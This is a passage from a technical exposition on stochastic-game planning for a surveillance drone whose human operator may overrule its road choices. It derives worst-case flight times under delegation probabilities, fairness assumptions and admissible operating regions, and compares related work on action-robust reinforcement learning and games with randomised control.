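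In practice, the games can often be solved in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues analysed a 6.2-million-state model of seven households sharing an electricity network in about 18 minutes on a desktop computer. On several of their models, each extra decimal place in the threshold added a roughly constant number of steps. The MDPs for the drone mission have only about 60,000 states.

### Why the bound covers fixed habits and pools of operators

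Suppose the drone's strategy σ₁ guarantees a cost of at most v, so E(σ₁, σ₂) ≤ v for every operator strategy σ₂. An operator with fixed habits picks option b in state s with probability p(b | s). The rule "after any history ending in s, pick b with probability p(b | s)" is itself an operator strategy, τ, so the bound applies to it and E(σ₁, τ) ≤ v. The proof doesn't use the values of p, so the planner doesn't have to know them.

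For a pool of operators, let operator i follow strategy τᵢ and be on duty with probability wᵢ. The average cost over the pool is

Σ wᵢ · E(σ₁, τᵢ) ≤ Σ wᵢ · v = v,

because the probabilities wᵢ add up to 1. The pool also amounts to a single strategy. After each history, it weights every operator's choice by the probability that this operator is on duty, given what has happened so far. An operator whose habits drift during the mission needs no separate proof, since a strategy can depend on the whole history.

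In the three-state game, the route through B has an average cost of 100 + 50q, where q is the probability of the long road, so the average never exceeds the guaranteed 150. The guarantee can't be lower, because the route costs exactly 150 if the operator always orders the long road.

The argument also covers operators who know something the planner doesn't, as long as that information doesn't help to predict the events that the model leaves to chance. An operator might follow one strategy after hearing that a vehicle has arrived at w3 and another without that news, and averaging over the two cases works as it does for a pool. But if the operator sends the drone to w5 exactly when fog is about to cover w5, images there will be worse than the model's probabilities imply. The mission can then take longer than v on average, even if those probabilities are right over all days.

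The equation takes a maximum because all the costs are at most v exactly when the largest one is. This does not require assuming that the operator is hostile. The maximum also affects the choice of plan, because the planner ranks plans by their worst cases. Muvvala and colleagues' objection that adversarial models make robots too cautious therefore concerns the choice of plan, and the bound remains valid.

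### What the guarantee still assumes

The bound holds for every operator strategy possible within the model. The operator can choose only from the listed roads and exit angles, and only at the model's decision points. The bound also requires the map and the cost of each leg to be correct. The probabilities of good images and of low or high workload, and the effects of fatigue, are also fixed, because they are matters of chance in the game.

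Errors in these probabilities can invalidate the bound, though some matter much less than others. If the workload were always high, the chance of a good image from a rested operator would be 0.8 instead of 0.85, and the average wait at a waypoint would rise from 1.8 to 2.5 time units, a small increase compared with legs of 60. If bad weather cut the chance to 0.1, the average wait would be 90 units per waypoint. An error can also change which plan is best. Lecture slides on the PRISM website describe a robot whose best first move switches between south and east when the transition probabilities change slightly.

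The guarantee also depends on which of the operator's actions the modeller counts as choices. Feng and colleagues leave image quality to chance, so their bound doesn't cover an operator who keeps rejecting good images. Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues (2021) adapted the drone mission in *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* and note that an operator can keep asking for a better image. Their version needs an extra assumption, discussed in a later section, to prevent this from continuing forever.

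Finally, both players see the complete state. The drone's strategy may depend on how many images the operator has taken, for example, so the drone must be able to count them. If a planner had only partial observations, many of these questions would become *undecidable*, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report this even for models with a single decision-maker.

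### Scoring missions that never finish

A drone might circle forever, and the model must assign a cost to that case. Chen and colleagues offer three options: zero, infinity, or the cost the drone accumulates along the way.

Scoring an unfinished mission as zero doesn't work for mission time, because the drone could get the best possible result by never finishing. Using the accumulated total works for time, since every leg adds 60 units and the total for an endless flight is infinite. It doesn't work for risk, because a drone can fly back and forth on safe roads forever without accumulating any. A score of infinity works for both, and Chen and colleagues consider it the natural choice for minimising completion time. They use zero mainly when a player wants to maximise a reward and shouldn't earn any for failing to finish. With a score of zero, the best strategy may have to depend on how much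 reward has built up so far, which makes the problem harder to solve.

Moves that carry no risk can also leave the equations with more than one solution. Suppose that from P the only road to the target crosses a restricted zone, at a risk of 1, but the drone can also fly to a safe point Q and back at no risk. The equations are v(P) = min(1, v(Q)) and v(Q) = v(P), and any common value from 0 to 1 solves them. Value iteration that starts at zero stays there, which is the risk of a drone that flies between P and Q forever. If unfinished missions count as infinite risk, the correct value is 1.

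Chen and colleagues solve this by first replacing every zero cost with a small positive cost ε. Each trip between P and Q now adds to the total, so the values rise until crossing the zone has a lower total cost, and they settle at v(P) = 1 and v(Q) = 1 + ε. The planner then restores the true costs and iterates again from these values until both equal 1.

### Stopping games

Many results about total cost avoid these complications by assuming a *stopping game*, which Castro and colleagues define as one that reaches a terminal state with probability 1 whatever strategies the two players follow. Expected total costs are then finite, and the min-max equation has only one solution, so value iteration can't converge to a wrong one. They also point out that the best-known general theorem on determinacy covers only bounded payoffs, so games with total costs, which can grow without limit, need a separate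 proof.

The three-state game is a stopping game, because repeated direct flights succeed eventually with probability 1 and any flight through B ends at C. Suppose the operator at B could also send the drone back to A for 50 units. The drone could then keep flying to B and the operator could keep returning it, so the game would no longer be stopping. Its worst-case value would still be 120, since the drone can fly direct and never visit B. A game can therefore have a finite value without being stopping, but finiteness has to be checked. Chen and colleagues check it by identifying the states with infinite expected cost and removing them before value iteration starts.

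The drone mission isn't a stopping game either, because every road runs both ways. A plan meant to finish the mission won't send the drone in circles, but an operator with full control at the checkpoints can, as the next section explains. Discounting would hide this problem by giving an endless mission a finite total. If each leg counted for 90% as much as the one before, flying forever at 60 units per leg would total 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600, which could look better than a long mission that finishes.

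### Two objectives at once

Feng and colleagues want missions that are both quick and safe. A specification with two objectives sets a limit on each, for example an expected time of at most 140 and at most 1.2 expected visits to restricted zones. A single drone strategy must meet both limits against every operator. A pair of limits is *Pareto optimal* if the drone can guarantee it but could not guarantee a lower limit on one objective without raising the other. All such pairs form the *Pareto curve*.

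For example, suppose that in the three-state game each direct attempt crosses a restricted zone once, the straight road from B also crosses it once, and the long road avoids it. The entries below are expected time and expected visits to the zone.

| Drone's strategy | Operator sends it straight on | Operator sends it round | Guaranteed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct until it succeeds | 120, 2 | 120, 2 | 120, 2 |
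| Direct once, then by way of B | 110, 1.5 | 135, 1 | 135, 1.5 |
| By way of B | 100, 1 | 150, 0 | 150, 1 |

The guaranteed pair for each row combines the worse time and the worse risk, even when they come from different operators. For the route through B, no operator causes both 150 units of time and one visit, but these are still the lowest values the drone can guarantee. The three pairs lie on a straight line from (120, 2) to (150, 1), which is the Pareto curve. On average, each additional direct attempt lowers the guaranteed time by 15 units and raises the guaranteed number of visits by 0.5. Memoryless deterministic strategies achieve the two endpoints, but the points between them require memory or randomisation.

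With two objectives, it can also matter who commits first. The limits of 140 and 1.2 lie below the curve, so the drone has no winning strategy for them. But if it knew the operator's strategy in advance, it could always meet both limits. Against an operator who orders the long road, it would try the direct flight once and then go by way of B, which gives (135, 1). Against an operator who sends it straight on, it would go to B at once, which gives (100, 1). For other operators, it can choose one of these two plans or mix them. Determinacy therefore fails, as Brenguier and Forejt (2016) recall in *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* for games with several total rewards.

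This makes games with several objectives much harder than MDPs, where a planner can find a suitable strategy in polynomial time by linear programming. Brenguier and Forejt describe an earlier algorithm that approximates the curve by considering longer and longer missions. Its intermediate curves can become arbitrarily complex even if the final one is simple. For stopping games with two total rewards, they prove that finitely many points determine the curve and that an algorithm can decide whether a player can guarantee a given pair of limits.

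Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games*, consider a player who must reach several targets, each with at least a given probability. Their algorithm approximates the curve to any chosen precision and, if interrupted, returns its current result with an error bound. Whether an exact method exists was an open question then, and according to *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2026), still only approximation is known to be possible in general. The 2026 paper studies a simpler version in which each objective must hold either with probability 1 or with some probability above zero. If all the objectives are of the same kind, the game is determined, and an algorithm can find the winner using memory polynomial in the size of the problem.

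For the drone game, Feng and colleagues approximate the curve from the drone's side. The method builds up a set of pairs the drone can guarantee and constructs winning strategies from it. Stopping early may leave out better trade-offs, but the drone can still guarantee every pair found so far.

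## How a delegation probability limits the adversary

Suppose the drone starts at w1, has to visit w2 and w6, and meets an operator with full control at the checkpoints. It flies to w2, and the operator sends it to r5. From there it can turn back to w2 or carry on through r4 to w5. If it turns back, the operator sends it to r5 again. If it carries on, the operator at w5 sends it back to r4. The drone chooses every move at r4 and r5, but it never gets beyond w2, r5, r4 and w5 to reach w6.

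Going to w6 first doesn't help. The operator there picks r3, which leads to w5 or back to w6, and at w5 the operator picks r3 again, so the drone never reaches w2. There are only two ways out of w1, so no drone strategy guarantees a finite expected time for this mission if the operator is unrestricted.

Feng and colleagues use a longer loop as their example, in which the drone flies from w2 to w6 to w5 and back to w2. That loop would complete the mission to visit w2 and w6, but a drone caught in it can't cover all six waypoints because it never visits w3 or w4. They consider operators who would trap the drone this way unrealistic, and add a delegation probability to the game to exclude them.

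### A draw at each checkpoint

In the game code on the PRISM website, a visit to a checkpoint has four steps, where p_del stands for the delegation probability:

1. The drone takes images until the operator has a good one.
2. The model makes a random draw, which gives "delegate" with probability p_del and "prescribe" otherwise.
3. After "delegate", the drone picks any road out of the checkpoint. After "prescribe", the operator picks any of the same roads.
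4. The model clears the result of the draw, and the drone flies the first leg.

Each visit to a checkpoint triggers a new draw with the same probability, even if the drone has only turned round and come back. The operator sets the exit angle after either result, so delegation covers only the choice of road.

Leaving images aside, the min-max equation for a checkpoint s becomes

v(s) = p_del · min over roads a of [60 + v(sₐ)] + (1 − p_del) · max over roads a of [60 + v(sₐ)],

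where sₐ is the drone's position after the first leg of road a. With p_del = 1 the drone picks every road, and with p_del = 0 the operator is unrestricted again.

Game theorists call this structure a *random-turn game*, in which a possibly biased coin decides who plays at every move. *Infinite-Duration Poorman-Bidding Games* (2018) builds such a game by splitting each position into three copies, one for chance and one for each player. From the chance copy, play passes to Player 1's copy with probability r and to Player 2's with probability 1 − r. That player then chooses the next position. The drone mission does the same with r = p_del, but only at the three checkpoints. Because the result is an ordinary turn-based stochastic game, the methods of the previous section still apply.

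### The worst-case flight time

Feng and colleagues plot the worst-case time for the mission to w1, w2 and w6 but give no formula. The road table is small enough that one can be derived by hand. The derivation below is not taken from their paper and ignores loitering time. A later section compares the result with the published curves.

Write p for p_del, and suppose the drone has visited w1 and w2 and is now at w5. If the operator delegates, the drone flies through r3 to w6, which takes 2 legs or 120 time units. If not, the operator sends it to r4. The drone turns back to w5, which also takes 120 units, and the situation is the same as before. The worst-case expected time x from w5 therefore satisfies

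x = 120p + (1 − p)(120 + x), which gives x = 120/p.

From w2, a delegated drone flies through r7 and r8 to w6 in 3 legs, or 180 units. Otherwise the operator sends it to r5 and it turns back, again at a cost of 120. The worst-case time y from w2 satisfies

y = 180p + (1 − p)(120 + y), which gives y = 60 + 120/p.

Both equations assume that the operator has no choice that is worse for the drone and that the drone has no better response. The road table, which lists the expected remaining flight time after the operator picks a road, confirms both assumptions.

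| Operator's pick | If the drone turns back | If the drone flies on |
|---|---|---|
| w5: r3 | 120 + 120/p | to w6: 120 |
| w5: r4 | 120 + 120/p | to w2: 240 + 120/p |
| w5: w4 | 120 + 120/p | through w3 to w2: 300 + 120/p |
| w2: r5 | 180 + 120/p | to w5: 180 + 120/p |
| w2: r6 | 180 + 120/p | through w3 and w4 to w5: 240 + 120/p |
| w2: r7 | 180 + 120/p | to w6: 180 |
| w2: r9 | 180 + 120/p | through w1 to w6: 300 |

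The drone takes the smaller entry in each row, and the operator picks the row where that entry is largest. The resulting value at w5 is 120 + 120/p, for r4 or w4, and at w2 it is 180 + 120/p, for r5 or r6. These are the values 120 + x and 120 + y in the equations.

The flight from w1 to w2 takes 120 units, so the whole mission takes 180 + 120/p. Flying to w6 first takes 180 units, and the remaining time is again 60 + 120/p, because w2 is 3 legs away and the operator can keep picking r3. The total is then 240 + 120/p, so the drone should start with w2.

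| Delegation probability | Average number of refusals | Worst-case expected flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 420 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1,380 |
| 0 | unlimited | unbounded |

The drone can guarantee these times with a simple rule. It flies to w2, leaves by r7 if the operator delegates, and turns back from any other road the operator picks. The mission then takes 300 units plus 120 for each refusal. The rule also limits how often missions run long, since the chance of k or more refusals is at most (1 − p)ᵏ. At p_del = 0.5, at most 1 mission in 16 takes 780 units or longer. At 0.1, at most about 12% take 2,700 or longer.

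Loitering has little effect. If the average wait at a waypoint is ℓ, the drone waits once at w1 and up to 1/p_del times on average at w2, so the total rises by at most ℓ(1 + 1/p_del). For a rested operator with ℓ ≈ 1.8, this bound is about 5 units at p_del = 0.5 and 19 at p_del = 0.1.

### Why a lower bound is enough

The planner needs only a lower bound on the delegation probability. A guarantee computed for p also holds for an operator who delegates with a higher probability d, because the game for p already allows that operator's behavior.

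To imitate it, the game's operator follows a rule whenever the draw gives "prescribe". With probability (d − p)/(1 − p), they pick the road that the drone would have picked, and otherwise they pick the road they want. The drone's road then comes up with total probability

p + (1 − p) · (d − p)/(1 − p) = d.

For example, suppose the planner assumes a delegation probability of 0.4 and the real operator delegates 70% of the time. The imitator then copies the drone after half of the "prescribe" draws, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The game allows operator strategies to randomize and to use knowledge of the drone's program, so the bound covers this strategy.

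The one condition on the drone is that its strategy must not depend on who picked the earlier roads. Otherwise, the drone might react differently to a real delegation than to an imitated one. The optimal memoryless strategy meets this condition because the model clears the result of each draw.

The rate d can also differ from visit to visit, as long as it never falls below p. Research on imprecise probabilities usually distinguishes an unknown probability that stays the same at every visit from one that may change within its interval each time, as *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (2018) does. For a delegation rate anywhere between p and 1, the worst case is the same either way, because the operator does the most damage by staying at p. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for another model-checking program, notes that the two interpretations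 agree in general for MDPs with interval probabilities when the quantity of interest is an expected reward or the chance of eventually reaching a target.

The lower bound has to hold at every visit, whatever happened before it, and not just on average. Suppose an operator delegates with probability 0.5 when first asked but only 0.2 after a refusal, perhaps because someone who has just overruled the drone expects to do so again. At a constant rate of 0.2, the worst-case expected time from w2 is 60 + 120/0.2 = 660. With the first draw at 0.5, it is 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × (120 + 660) = 480, which makes the whole mission 600. A planner who used 0.5 throughout would promise 420, which is too low, while one who used 0.2 throughout would promise 780, which is safe but pessimistic.

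### Adversaries that take over with a fixed probability

Robotics researchers arrived at a similar model from a different problem, which was how to train a controller that copes with pushes, slips and inaccurate physics. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define a *probabilistic action-robust MDP*. At each step, the agent's chosen action goes ahead with probability 1 − α, and with probability α an adversary's action replaces it. If the agent follows strategy π and the adversary follows π̄, the system behaves as if it followed the mixture

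(1 − α)π + απ̄,

and the agent looks for the π with the best result against the worst π̄. The adversary's share α plays the role of 1 − p_del.

In Tessler and colleagues' model, the adversary can take over at any step, while the operator in the drone mission can take over only at checkpoints. Tessler and colleagues also discount later rewards, so their worst case stays finite even if the adversary has permanent control.

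Tessler and colleagues prove that some optimal strategy for the agent is memoryless and deterministic, and that neither side gains from committing second. In a *robust MDP*, the designer supplies a set of possible transition probabilities and the planner prepares for the worst member. Tessler and colleagues also show that choosing α produces such a set automatically, with one member for each way the adversary could use its share. They consider this a major advantage, because specifying the set by hand is difficult, but also a restriction, because many kinds of error can't be represented by a set of this form. Similarly, p_del saves the designers from describing the operator's habits, but it doesn't let them include the knowledge that an operator never picks r8.

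They mention that α could depend on the state. For the drone, each checkpoint would then have its own delegation rate, which can change the plan. Suppose the operator delegates with probability 0.2 at w2 and 0.6 at w5 and w6. If the planner uses the lowest rate everywhere, it computes a guarantee of 780 and sends the drone to w2 first. With separate rates, starting at w2 guarantees 508, because a drone refused there can continue to w5 and ask again. Starting at w6 guarantees 240 + 120/0.6 = 440, so the drone should go to w6 first.

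Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated robots, without human operators. They trained controllers against adversaries with α between 0.01 and 0.2, then removed the adversary and tested the controllers with random disturbances and with robots of different mass. On a one-legged hopping robot, α between 0.1 and 0.15 worked best. On most of the robots, training against the adversary improved performance even when nothing went wrong. These results support using the model to train controllers, but an α of 0.1 corresponds to an operator who delegates 90% of the time, a much milder case than most of those in the flight-time table.

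Later work has developed the idea in two directions. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) keeps the fixed takeover probability and gives an algorithm that learns a robust strategy in close to the minimum number of trials. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead lets the adversary add a small disturbance to every action. This suits motor forces, which can be slightly wrong, but not a choice of road such as r7, because roads are separate options that can't be changed by a small amount.

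### When one draw settles the whole mission

The formula 180 + 120/p_del depends on a new draw at each visit. Suppose instead that the operator decides once, before take-off, whether to leave every road choice to the drone or make them all. With probability p_del the flight takes 300 units, and otherwise the drone may never finish. The expected time is therefore unbounded for any p_del below 1, even though the average delegation rate over many missions would be the same as before.

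*The Complexity of Games with Randomised Control* (Bahmani, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the timing of the random draw for control of positions changes a game. In one example, a player wants to move a token from a start position to a target. The start leads to two junctions, and each junction leads to the target or back to the start. A fair coin decides whether the player or an opponent controls a position.

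If the coin is flipped again at every visit, the player wins with probability 1. The opponent can send the token back many times, but eventually the player controls a junction and moves to the target.

Now suppose the coin is flipped only on the first visit to each position, and control stays fixed from then on. If the opponent controls the start, it sends the token to one junction. The player wins if the coin gives them control there, and otherwise the opponent moves the token back and forth forever, so the player's chance is 1/2. If the player controls the start, they can try the second junction if they lose the first, so their chance rises to 3/4. Overall, the player wins with probability 5/8. If all the coins are flipped before the game begins and both sides see the results, the player's chance drops to 1/2, because an opponent who controls the start can head for a junction it already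 knows it controls.

Applying the same three rules to the drone mission at p_del = 0.5 gives the right-hand column below.

| When chance decides who controls a position | Bahmani and colleagues' example | Drone reaches both w2 and w6 |
|---|---|---|
| At every visit | 1 | 1 |
| At the first visit only | 5/8 | 3/4 |
| Before the start, known to both sides | 1/2 | 7/8 |

When control is fixed at the first visit, the drone flies to w2 and has an even chance of controlling it. If the operator controls w2 instead, the drone can still reach w5 from either r5 or r6 for a second draw, so it fails only if the operator controls both. When the draws happen before take-off, the drone knows which checkpoints it controls and can plan around the others. It then fails only if the operator controls all three. So knowing the draws in advance helps the drone on this map, although it hurts the player in Bahmani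 and colleagues' example. In both lower rows, some missions never end, so the expected time is infinite.

Fresh draws also make the games easier to solve. A game with a new draw at each visit can be converted into a stochastic game of similar size. If control stays fixed after the first visit, the stochastic game must also include who controls each position visited so far, so its size can grow exponentially. Bahmani and colleagues prove that deciding whether the player can reach a given winning probability is PSPACE-complete in this case, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The difference hardly matters with only three checkpoints, but it could on a large road network.

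Real operators probably fall somewhere between deciding anew at each visit and deciding once per mission. Someone who distrusts the drone today will likely overrule it at several checkpoints in a row. The planner can allow for this by using the lowest delegation probability such a person might have, but if some operators never delegate, that probability is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

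### Chains of checkpoints and irreversible choices

On the drone's map, a single delegation at w2 is enough to finish the mission. Other maps could require several in a row. Suppose a route passes three checkpoints, and at each one the operator has a road that takes the drone back to the first. Let Eₙ be the average number of decisions before the operator delegates n times in succession. The drone first needs n − 1 delegations in a row and then one more, and a refusal at that point sends it back to the beginning:

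Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₙ, so Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1)/p.

With p = 0.5 and E₀ = 0, this gives an average of 2, 6 and 14 decisions for one, two and three delegations in a row, and 2,046 for ten. At p = 0.9, three delegations take only about 3.7 decisions on average. The worst-case time stays finite for any positive p, but on a long chain it can be too large to be useful.

Delegation eventually frees the drone from a loop through repeated visits to a checkpoint, but it protects far less against a choice that can't be undone. If one road out of a checkpoint leads to the loss of the drone, a worst-case operator picks it at the first opportunity, so the drone survives the visit with probability p_del. After three such checkpoints, its chance of survival is p_del³, which is 12.5% at p_del = 0.5 and about 73% at 0.9.

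Both cases occur on the map with the restricted zone at r8. At w2 the operator can send the drone to r7, the road towards the zone, but r7 is unrestricted and the drone can turn back. At w6 the operator can send it straight to r8. A drone that flies to w6 first therefore enters the zone with probability 1 − p_del in the worst case, however it plans the rest of the mission.

A drone that starts with w2 can avoid r8. It turns back from r5, r6 and r7, and when the operator delegates, it returns through w1 and reaches w6 by r1 and r2. From w2 that route takes 300 units instead of 180, which raises the guaranteed mission time to 300 + 120/p_del. At p_del = 0.5, the guaranteed time rises from 420 to 540 units. This plan guarantees zero risk even when the delegation probability is low, because the operator never gets a choice that leads directly into the zone.

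The delegation probability p_del does not protect the drone from the restricted exit angle at w5, because the operator sets exit angles even after delegating. The drone can avoid that restriction only by staying away from w5.

Tessler and colleagues may have run into a related limit. Their method performed worse than ordinary training on an inverted pendulum, where the controller has to keep a pole balanced. They suggest two possible explanations, that a strong adversary makes the task impossible and that they had tuned the settings on the hopping robot.

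### Estimating the delegation probability

Feng and colleagues argue that p_del is a weaker assumption than a full distribution over roads and easier to measure. It doesn't depend on a particular map or mission, so designers could estimate it by counting how often an operator delegated during training or on earlier flights.

A planner needs seven independent probabilities to describe the road choices at w2, w5 and w6: three for the four roads at w2, and two each for w5 and w6, which have three roads each. A new map requires new probabilities. The delegation model needs only one probability, and every logged decision at any checkpoint helps estimate it.

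For example, if an operator delegated in 60 of 100 independent decisions, the standard error is about 0.05. Because a lower bound is enough, a cautious planner can subtract two standard errors and use 0.5, which raises the guaranteed time only from 380 to 420. Errors matter more when the rate is low, because the time depends on 1/p_del. Using 0.2 when the true rate is 0.1 gives a guaranteed time of 780 instead of 1,380.

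The weak point is the claim that the delegation rate carries over from one mission to another, which Feng and colleagues did not test. Operators may well delegate when they have no preference and refuse when they have one. Suppose half of the logged decisions were routine, and operators delegated 90% of them. In the other half, they preferred a road that the drone wouldn't have taken, and delegated only 10%. The log would show a 50% delegation rate, and the planner would compute a worst-case time of 420. If the checkpoint at w2 is of the second kind, however, the worst-case time is 1,380. A useful log would therefore record what the drone would have done at each checkpoint, as well as whether the operator delegated. Measured delegation rates appear in a later section.

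Feng and colleagues also propose making delegation depend on the operator's condition. Operators might, for instance, delegate more when tired or under a high workload. The effect on the guarantee depends on how long the condition lasts. Suppose the delegation rate is 0.3 under low workload and 0.7 under high. The published model draws a new workload before each image, so the rate averages about 0.49 over good images and the worst-case time is about 426. If the workload instead stays low or high for a whole mission, with equal chances, the worst-case times are 580 and about 351. Their average is about 466, which is higher than 426 because constant low workload lengthens the mission more than constant high workload shortens it.

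Such a model also links the operator's two roles. A tired operator takes worse images, which lengthens the loitering, but may hand over more road choices, which shortens the flight. With legs of 60 units and loiters of 10, the second effect could easily be larger. The proposal leaves open the empirical question of whether fatigue makes operators delegate more.

### Delegation that depends on disagreement

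In the drone game, the probability of delegation does not depend on which road the drone would take. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory* (Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó, 2026) instead makes it depend on the proposed actions. In this model, a human and an AI system each propose an action, and a rule decides whose action is carried out by comparing how often each of them has chosen each action in the current state.

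The comparison uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, D, which is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies. With entropy in bits, D runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. The AI system acts when D is below a lower threshold, and the human acts when D is above an upper one. Between the thresholds, the human acts with probability D, so the delegation probability is 1 − D.

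Suppose the drone always proposes r7 at w2, while the operator proposes r7 half the time and r5 the other half. The average distribution is 75% r7 and 25% r5, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The separate entropies are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, so D = 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. This value of D is in the middle range, between the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.85 that Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó use in one of their simulations, so the operator delegates with probability 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. If the operator proposes r7 only 5% of the time, D is slightly above 0.85 and delegation stops.

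The arbitration rule reverses the protection that p_del provides, because it gives full control to an operator who keeps disagreeing and sending the drone to r5, the very operator p_del has to restrain. As long as D stays in the middle range, p_del is above 0.15, and the lower-bound argument limits the mission to 180 + 120/0.15 = 980 units. When D is above the upper threshold, there is no limit and the endless loop returns.

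Learning doesn't remove the problem. In the model, the AI system shifts its choices towards whichever action is carried out, while the human adjusts only when the two already nearly agree. In simulations with two states and two actions, where a program played the human, their choices coincided in most settings after about 15,000 steps, and the AI system then acted on its own. A drone that learned this way would regain control at w2 by coming to pick r5, the road that had kept it from w6.

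## Other ways to exclude unrealistic operators

Designers have to estimate a delegation probability before they can use it, and an estimate from one mission may not hold for the next. Several other assumptions also rule out an operator who traps the drone. They differ in how much knowledge of the operator they require and in what the planner can guarantee, which may be an average time, eventual completion, or only a sensible attempt.

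### Fairness

An operator who sends the drone to r5 at every visit to w2, forever, never uses the other three roads. A *fairness assumption* rules this out by requiring an operator who gets an option infinitely often to take it infinitely often. Castro and colleagues define this for stochastic games. For an endless run ω, let inf(ω) be the set of states that ω visits infinitely often. The run is fair if, for every operator state v in inf(ω), every state the operator can choose at v is also in inf(ω). An operator strategy is fair if the run is fair with probability 1, whatever the drone does.

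Suppose the operator never delegates but is fair. The drone flies to w2, turns back from r5 and r6, and flies on from r7 or r9, since both let it reach w6 without asking the operator again. If the drone kept returning to w2, the operator would eventually pick r7, so the mission ends with probability 1, and proving this requires no estimates.

The paper's main example is a robot that crosses a four-by-four grid and collects a reward in each cell. An opponent controls a traffic light and tries to keep the total reward low. Green makes the robot move forward, yellow makes it move sideways, and red keeps it where it is. If the light is off, the robot chooses between moving forward and sideways. An opponent who always shows yellow keeps the robot on the grid forever, but a fair one has to show green eventually.

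The robot's moves fail with probability 0.1, and its best strategy earns 5.55 on average. A failed move leaves the robot in place, where it collects the same reward again, so it collects each cell's reward 1/0.9 times on average. The 5.55 is therefore consistent with a total of 5 without failures. Larger grids show the same pattern. On a 60 by 8 grid, the average is 26.66 when moves fail 10% of the time and 48 when they fail half the time, and both figures correspond to 24 without failures.

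The main theorem covers games that are *stopping under fairness*, which end with probability 1 whenever the opponent plays fairly, whatever the system does. To check this, it is enough to have the opponent choose uniformly at random and test whether the system can keep the game from ending, which takes polynomial time. Castro and colleagues prove that these games are determined, so it makes no difference who commits to a strategy first, and that both sides have memoryless, deterministic optimal strategies.

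Castro and colleagues also prove that the value is the *greatest* solution of the min-max equation. For example, suppose an opponent's only decision is whether to wait, which earns the robot nothing, or to let the robot collect a reward of 1 and finish. The equation is v = min(v, 1), which every v from 0 to 1 solves. The value is 1 because a fair opponent must eventually let the robot collect the reward, whereas one who could wait forever would hold it to 0. Value iteration therefore has to start above the answer and work down. As a safe starting point, they use the best total the system can earn against an opponent who chooses with equal odds.

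In their version of the drone mission, the drone earns a reward for each waypoint it photographs for the first time, and the operator tries to keep the total reward low. The drone breaks down with probability S on an ordinary road and always breaks down on a dangerous one. The operator delegates with probability D at checkpoints. The table gives the expected reward on three random maps of each size, with S = 0.05.

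| Waypoints | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.72, 12.47, 13.14 | 20.49, 12.77, 17.05 |
| 8 | 17.88, 40.59, 24.6 | 26, 42.21, 30.87 |
| 10 | 39.76, 28.7, 19.76 | 42.13, 30.77, 24.56 |

More delegation raises the reward on every map, by 2% to 45% depending on the roads. The computations took between a second and 15 minutes on a laptop.

The study provides little information about the road loops of the previous section. Every road carries some chance of a breakdown, so a drone that flies in circles eventually breaks down and the game ends even without the fairness assumption. The assumption is needed for loitering to get better images, because only that can go on forever.

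### Why fairness does not limit the mission time

In both of these games, the opponent wants a low reward, and stalling is a good way to keep it low unless fairness forbids it. The mission to w2 and w6 reverses the roles. The total is now flight time, which the drone tries to keep low and the worst-case operator tries to keep high. Castro and colleagues warn that similar results may not hold if the players exchange roles, and the drone mission shows how they can fail.

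Let ε be the probability that the operator at w2 picks one of the two helpful roads, r7 or r9. The operator is fair as long as every road has a nonzero probability. Each refusal adds 120 time units, and the operator refuses (1 − ε)/ε times on average. Refusals therefore add an average of 11,880 units to the mission when ε = 0.01 and 119,880 when ε = 0.001. Flying on to w5 doesn't help if the operator picks r3 just as rarely. The expected mission time is finite for each of these operators, but no single bound holds for all of them, so the worst-case expected time is unbounded, as it was without fairness.

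A single fair operator can also have an infinite average. Take one who picks a helpful road with probability 1/2 at the first request, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The chance that the drone is still waiting after k requests is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1).

This shrinks to zero, so the mission ends with probability 1. The average number of requests, however, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. (The preprint by Castro and colleagues states that the expected total is finite against every fair strategy. A game with one decision, to continue for a reward of 1 or to stop, is a counterexample if the opponent stops according to this rule. The statement needs a memoryless opponent. The value of their games is still finite, because an opponent who wants a low total can always use a memoryless fair strategy.)

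A delegation probability is a quantitative form of fairness, since it guarantees the drone's preferred road a minimum probability at every visit. Without that minimum, fairness can't protect the drone from irreversible choices either. A fair operator may send it down a road that destroys it on the first visit, because fairness restricts only decisions that come up infinitely often. For the same reason, no finite log is enough to refute the fairness assumption, since an operator who has refused r7 a thousand times may still pick it next.

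### Regions of allowed odds

A model can restrict the operator to a range of probabilities, which is a middle course between fixed probabilities and complete freedom. At a checkpoint with three roads, a triangle can show every possible set of probabilities. Each corner represents an operator who always takes the same road, and every other point represents an operator who mixes roads with fixed probabilities. Feng and colleagues use the term *admissible operating region* for the part of the triangle that the model allows. This region is the whole triangle for an unrestricted operator and a single point for an operator with fixed probabilities. To define a region between these extremes, designers can estimate three distributions from data and allow every point in the smaller triangle that has them as its corners.

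The planner then has to consider only the corners. The average cost of a visit is Σ μ(a) · [60 + v(sₐ)], where μ(a) is the probability of road a and sₐ is the position after its first leg. This is linear in μ, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. Feng and colleagues note that a corner can represent one operator who returns to the checkpoint repeatedly or one member of a group.

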